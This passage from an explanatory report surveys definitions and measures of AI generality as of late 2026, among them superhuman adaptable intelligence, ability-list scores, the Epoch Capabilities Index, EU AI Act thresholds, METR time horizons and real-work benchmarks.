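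The interesting blind spots are problems that have a pattern and are worth solving, but that some other system could solve and people can't. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence is one example, since AlphaFold can do it by computation and nobody can do it by eye. But as Ngo noted, people learn to do a great deal that evolution didn't prepare them for. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. This seems like good evidence that people are general in Hassabis's sense. It doesn't show what share of worthwhile problems they could never learn to solve. LeCun's claim about problems nobody can imagine is almost impossible to check, because anyone who gave an example would have imagined it.

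The two men disagreed less about the AI of the time. In January of that year, Fortune (2026) reported from the Davos meeting that both had said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. They spoke before most of the year's advances, including those on ARC-AGI-3.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three colleagues then proposed a replacement for AGI, *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define SAI as the ability to adapt until it exceeds people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want to measure it against human ability.

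They think a goal for the field should be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these conditions. They consider a definition based on human abilities inconsistent because those abilities aren't general. OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. That objection is weak because Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, is a weighted average, so a system can score higher than another without doing well everywhere.

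Goldfeder and colleagues give several arguments for specialising:

- A system has finite energy. If it divides that energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share falls to zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do those better.
- Training on one task can interfere with another. Some large models already send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, which the paper takes as an acknowledgement of the problem.
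- Planning is intractable in the worst case, but a system that handles only certain environments and goals can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases.
- AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. A system that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at them.

They don't see this as a challenge to Sutton's bitter lesson. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

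The energy argument is the least convincing of these. Nobody expects a general system to do infinitely many tasks, and dividing energy into a share for each task assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. When tasks overlap, as with the laundry robots, practice on one can make another easier to learn. The interference argument has better support, such as Gato's lower scores on Atari. But a model that divides its work internally is still one model to its users, and the paper accepts that a single system might match a specialist in that way.

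Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that language models are the right basis for SAI, partly because errors build up. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, a text of *n* tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Models such as o3, which tests its programs against slower versions, don't fit the second assumption. Goldfeder's group prefers world models, like those in the Dreamer programs, and systems that learn from unlabelled data, but warns against the whole field settling on one design.

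Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* called the proposal a "much-needed pivot". A blog post, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts* (2026), agreed that human intelligence is specialised and that AGI lacks a good definition, but disagreed with the paper about specialisation. In response to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had sided with him, the paper argues that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

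SAI differs less from AGI than its name suggests. A system that can learn to beat people at *any* human task has at least as much range as most definitions of AGI require. But SAI drops the requirement that one trained model have all the skills at once. AlphaZero's method, which produced a separate champion for each of three games, is a small example of what SAI allows.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't help us choose between the two goals. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorems apply to learning how to learn as well as to learning, so no system can adapt quickly to every possible task. SAI avoids this problem by counting only tasks that people can do or that are useful, and a definition of AGI can do the same. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined "utility" and leave that to others.

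Speed of learning is also harder to measure than they suggest, because a system that has already practised similar tasks will look like a faster learner. Unlike a measure of speed alone, Chollet's definition corrects for this head start, at least in theory.

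## How can generality be measured?

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence exactly, so people who want a number use more practical measures. Some score a system on a list of human abilities, and others look for a common factor in the test results of many systems. European law uses a written definition, supported by a count of the calculations used in training.

### A list of human abilities

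The best-known list comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this precise, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises a century of research on which mental test results correlate in people. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all the main IQ tests now follow it.

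One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They built their list of ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
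| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the spelling mistakes in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
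| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Pick the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The largest gap is long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. They could use what was in the current conversation but kept nothing afterwards. Developers compensate by putting large amounts of material, such as a whole codebase, into the model's context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a long context takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up over days or weeks, so it can make a system look more general than it is.

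"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. The weights within each ability are also choices. Planning counts for 1% of the total score, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Inferring a hidden rule from feedback also counts for 1%, although that is much of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. A model could go from failing ARC-AGI-3's games to mastering them and gain only a few points.

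According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an advantage of the list is that psychologists had settled its structure before anyone tested a model. A developer therefore can't leave out the areas where its own model is weak. But the list defines breadth as coverage of ten areas, and a system can get full marks without succeeding at an unfamiliar kind of task. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have trained on the tests. This exposes memorised answers, but not heavy practice on that type of question.

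A test designed for people may also not measure the same thing in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a comparison in which language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not match their rankings on corresponding practical tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the test tended to rank lower on the task. Because sexism and racism are attitudes rather than abilities, the result supports caution about using human tests on machines more than it refutes this particular test.

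These scores are now old. The project's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2025 figures. Anyone can score a newer model by checking it by hand against the method's task descriptions, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

### Google DeepMind's profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, criticises earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also lists two faculties that combine the others,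 problem solving and social cognition.

Their procedure has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools.
3. For each faculty, evaluators report what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

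The result is a profile of ten percentiles. This avoids the problem of weights, but it can still mislead a reader about what counts as average. A person who scored above the human median on all ten faculties would be unusual, because most people are below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would.

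Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may be unable to separate them. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A system whose harness keeps a good long-term store of notes could then get credit for memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the notes as a workaround.

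So far the framework is a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and there are no good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Anyone who does want a single score has to decide how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The *arithmetic mean* adds the *n* scores and divides by *n*. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the *n*th root. Here are three invented systems, each tested on four abilities:

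| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uneven | 80%, 80%, 80%, 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Uneven, slightly improved | 80%, 80%, 80%, 1% | 60.25% | 27% |

The first two systems are equally general by the arithmetic mean, but the second scores 0% by the geometric mean because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Which mean is better depends on the work. A system with no long-term memory can translate letters all day, but it can't learn an office job over several months. The third row shows a drawback of the geometric mean. A gain of one percentage point, probably too small for the tests to detect reliably, raises the score from 0% to 27%.

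Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that it can hide a crippling weakness. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall and zero on memory storage, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the average. He uses a family of means,

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* sets how harshly the formula treats weaknesses. With *p* = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He started from slightly earlier figures that gave GPT-5 a total of 58%:

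| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 gets 16% at *p* = 0 only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean would otherwise be zero. Replacing zeros with one billionth would give about 8%, and replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. The final score depends less on this choice, and would still be about 22% with no replacement.

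Fourati's measure heavily penalizes a single gap. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90% on the arithmetic mean but only about 38% on his measure. He argues this strictness is realistic, partly because the 24% his measure gives is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. That agreement was probably a coincidence. GPT-5.5 reached 85% on the same puzzles in April 2026, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, but if it still had no long-term memory storage, it couldn't have scored above 38% on Fourati's measure.

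On another list of abilities, the averaging rule hardly matters. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 15 language models on a scale of difficulty in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33 by the arithmetic mean, 5.26 by the geometric and 5.19 by the harmonic. Language models are fairly even across these areas, none of which requires remembering anything from a week earlier. The averaging rule matters only if the list includes something that models can't do, so the abilities need to be chosen first.

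### A common factor behind many tests

Psychologists arrived at their lists of abilities through *factor analysis*, and researchers can apply the same method to AI systems directly. Suppose 500 pupils take tests in vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, and those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis finds how much of this pattern a single hidden number per pupil, *g*, would explain. It treats each standardised score as

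score = λ · *g* + everything else,

where λ, the test's *loading*, is the correlation between the test and the hidden number. If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and nothing else connects the tests, the correlations between pairs of tests should be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from pupil to pupil and calculates its share of the total variation. That share would be 25% for four unrelated tests and 100% for four tests that ranked and spaced the pupils identically.

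*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this definition. Some have used it, including David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who analysed 591 language models on 12 tests in 2024 and found a strong general factor. The number of models exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because many open models are retrained versions of the same few originals. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes the 591 as only "nominally distinct".

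Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar agreement among 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). It measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranks AI models, where 1 means identically and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 across all pairs. It was nearly as high for pairs from different categories (0.68) as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

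Epoch AI took this agreement as a reason to combine benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index also makes it possible to compare old and new models. No single benchmark does this well, because GPT-4 would score near zero on the hardest tests of 2026, and the newest models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023.

The method comes from school examinations, where pupils sit different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. The expected score is

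1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take a benchmark with *D* = 150 and α = 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known results. Two models need not have taken any test in common, as long as other models link them. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect A with C.

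The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 scores 126 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro follows with 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 with 162.5 in June. Each of the last two scores is uncertain by about three points either way, so their order is unclear. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. It has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 isn't "twice as capable" as one that scores 80. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

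Using a single scale assumes that a test that is hard for one system is hard for all. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that people and models don't fit on the same scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It rates each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Even among models, Epoch AI has found a second pattern in the scores, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

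### Does a common factor show breadth?

In a group of children aged 5 to 15, the older ones will do better at reading, arithmetic and the long jump. Factor analysis of their scores will find a strong common factor, but that factor will mostly reflect age, so it would not show that reading and jumping use the same ability.

For AI models, the equivalent of age is the scale of training. Two studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, including Ilić and Gignac's, found that many abilities correlate strongly with the computation used in a model's initial training. If two abilities each correlate at 0.9 with computation and nothing else connects them, they will correlate at 0.81 with each other. Developers also train on much the same public text, and a company that can afford better data for programming can usually afford better data for medicine. The common factor could therefore reflect general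 reasoning, or bigger budgets spent on many subjects. One way to find out is to compare models trained with similar amounts of computation, as a psychologist would compare children of the same age.

Even a factor that reflected real reasoning wouldn't show how broad the models are, because the analysis covers only the tests included in it. Chess programs of different strengths would probably rank in much the same order on openings, endgames and fast games. This would produce a dominant common factor even though the programs can only play chess. The method also detects only differences between systems, so if every model scored zero on long-term memory, it would miss GPT-5's largest gap on the ability list. The ECI is better understood as a measure of the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, averaged over the kinds of task that people have made into benchmarks.

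The common factor has also weakened. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that on a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models had arrived. Over the same period, the ratio of the first component to the second fell from 15:1 to 1.8:1. The second component therefore now accounts for about 36%, or nearly all the rest, so the four tests now seem to measure two things instead of one. This doesn't mean that models became narrower. If some of the children got intensive coaching in arithmetic, their arithmetic scores would follow their age less closely, but they would be no worse at reading. Training in reasoning may likewise have improved some scores much more than others.

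A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal components to identify the most advanced models under the European Union's AI Act. That use seems suitable because it concerns how capable a model is. Applying the Act also requires determining which models are general.

### The legal line in the European Union

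The AI Act requires companies that provide *general-purpose AI models* in the EU to document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Models in research or development before release are exempt. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other systems. The Act does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range.

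A company needs to know whether the duties apply to it, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that is easier to check. A model should normally count if both of these are true:

- Its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

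A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with a billion parameters, the size the Commission had in mind, would reach 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 3 × 10²³, so it would count. The draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

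The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It included images and video because they can show almost anything.

Computation measures how much training a model had, and a developer can spend any amount of it on one task. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and gives examples of models that used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, and can still be too narrow:

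| What the model was trained for | Meets the two-part test? | General-purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A broad range of text from the internet | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Composing songs with lyrics | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Sharpening or repairing images | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
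| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Forecasting the weather | No | No |

(The image row is odd because the Commission treats a model that sharpens photographs as meeting the test, even though it doesn't turn text into images.) Under the same exception, a model below the threshold counts if it is unusually general. A robot model that produced only movements would fail the test however many household jobs it could do, so it could count only under this exception.

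The two-part test therefore settles the easy cases. In a hard case, such as a speech model that can also summarise and translate, the decision still depends on "significant generality" and "a wide range", which nobody has measured. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

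Burden and colleagues propose a way for regulators to measure ability directly. Their method rates how much each test question demands of each ability, then finds the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time. They would like each level to reflect the share of people who could answer a question, so that one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. The highest levels are hard to check because confirming level 5 would take about 100,000 volunteers.

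They leave the pass mark to the authorities, though it affects which models pass much more than the averaging rule does. Some small and old models pass at 3.0 to 3.5, while only o1 of the 15 passes at 4.5. They suggest that 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model and name GPT-4o as an example, but in their table GPT-4o falls just short at 3.90. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, also fails with 3.73, while a model with 14 billion parameters that learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 passes with 4.13. It is hard to believe that this smaller model is general-purpose and that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are not.

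## How general are the AI systems of late 2026?

Some people in the industry think AGI is already here. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said when presenting GPT-6 Astra in September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, so it is hard to know what evidence would prove them wrong.

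### Here, not yet, or beside the point

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Brockman gave narrower reasons, stressing how fast Astra can operate a computer, for example to fill out forms, and pointing to its ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, made a more careful case that language models were already generally intelligent, in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, before Astra came out. They use the standard we apply to people, who count as generally intelligent even though nobody is good at everything. By that standard, a machine needs enough breadth, and enough depth in each area, but it doesn't have to be perfect or work the way a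 person does.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig date AGI earlier still, to the first large language models, because those models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. People differ in this respect, since brain damage can destroy someone's speech but leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess intact.

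Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had proposed. They would count success on eight of its ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Three of the ten require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that passed the other seven would still need to pass one of these three, so the test measures difficulty as well as breadth, and very few people would pass it.

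Goertzel complained that Astra lacks a creative spark, and Bach that current models need too much data and computing power. Bach expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to have been trained on far less text. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

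Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a third position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, exactly when a model crosses a threshold for AGI does not matter much.

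### Astra's uneven scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results beside those of earlier ones. Some of them bear on breadth:

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics with a definite answer | 83.0% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs on screen | 65.7% | — | 72.6% |
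| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks from many industries | 53.6% | — | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs done by typing commands | 37.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| ExploitGym | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows that run across several business applications | 18.1% | 31.4% | 41.4% |

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems to be hard even for specialists, and each has an answer that a program can check. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, sets jobs such as updating sales and support records according to a company's rules, and a program checks whether the right data ended up in the right place. Agents' Last Exam is meant to represent the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, so in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases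 on GDPx* they criticise tests of this kind for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations.

Astra's scores of 97.6% on one test and 41.4% on another don't by themselves show that it is better at mathematics than at office work, because test writers choose how hard to make each test. Very few people could solve even one Tier 4 problem, while a trained office worker could probably do most of the tasks in AutomationBench, given time. Compared with people, then, Astra has very uneven abilities.

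The newest models are uneven too. Kan and colleagues tested them on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

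### How long a task can they finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the (shorter) length at which it should succeed four times out of five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

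probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5's 50% horizon and 25 minutes for its 80% horizon. These give a β of about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's chance of completing an eight-hour task at about 27%, and its 99% horizon at half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

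A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of the best model METR had measured by January 2026 at about five hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

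These long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By May it was calling any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. It has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different treatments of the human times, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double a horizon or more than halve it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that increasing the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

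METR's tasks are a limited measure of breadth, mainly because they come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR compared other fields in 2025, it found that time horizons had grown at similar rates but from very different starting points. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, with the widely cited software horizon among the longer ones.

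### Real work

Horizons are also shorter when the tasks come from someone's actual job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its internal research work. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on inference, the software that runs trained models.

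Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those METR's trend would predict. For the same models, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, he calculates a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

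Naam converted the predictions from scores on Epoch AI's index rather than taking them from METR's measurements, and some of the tasks that employees give an agent may be impossible, but a gap this large is probably real. In the OpenAI figures, the agent succeeds on nearly half of three-hour jobs but on only 80% of jobs that take about 12 minutes. Length seems to matter less in real work than in METR's tests, and something else must account for many of the failures.

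Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of AI systems on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the paid professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

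The best rate was 2.5% when the test came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) These results predate Astra and Fable 5.2. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

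Fable 5's rate of 15.8% is far too low to support the claim that AI outperforms people at most paid work. But Fable 5 is compared with a different professional on each project. If the 23 fields were equally common, a person who did flawless work in one field and none in the others would score about 4%, so Fable 5's result shows more breadth than most people could manage.

High scores also wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a real job is neither.

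### What seems to be missing

GPT-5 received zero for storing long-term memories in the ability-based AGI score of 2025, and lasting learning is still one of the gaps that critics mention most. It matters because experienced employees have spent months learning things that nobody wrote down. METR times people who are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

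Most of the evidence on the other side is about note-taking. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier parts of the work for details missing from the notes. It also scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving the right item from texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show memory, but learning also requires getting better at later jobs because of earlier ones. A few models did improve in this way at the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, but ten plays of one game provide far less experience than a year in an office.

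Open-ended judgement is harder to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the new tasks that involve judgement. In one task, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

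Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two findings are consistent only if a model can clear the bar without being useful in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

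Physical skill is the clearest gap for Astra, which has no body. Robot models such as π0.7 have made real progress but are still less reliable on new tasks than on familiar ones. The coffee test, an old proposal credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. Even if π0.7's successor passes, Astra won't be more general, because abilities spread over several systems are not the abilities of any one of them. AGI Society makes the same point about OpenAI's models. Whether physical skill should count at all depends on the definition used, and several leave it out.

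### Do models only excel where a program can check the answer?

A popular explanation for the models' uneven abilities is that reinforcement learning needs a way to check every attempt. A program that checks an attempt in one second can check a million in about 280 hours, while an expert who needs 20 minutes for each would take more than 300,000 hours. If this is right, models should become very good at mathematics and coding, where programs can check many answers, and lag at choosing a research direction or writing a novel.

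METR's results fit this, and so does its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Astra's own scores fit less well with the idea that AI systems do best on work that can be checked automatically. Programs can check the results of AutomationBench and ExploitGym, but Astra fails more than half the tasks in each. OpenAI's agents fail at most of the complex inference coding, though code is the standard example of checkable work. Automatic checking is evidently not enough to ensure good performance. Office workflows and large codebases are full of local rules and misleading details that mathematics problems lack, so the apparent effect of checking may be partly an effect of how self-contained the task is.

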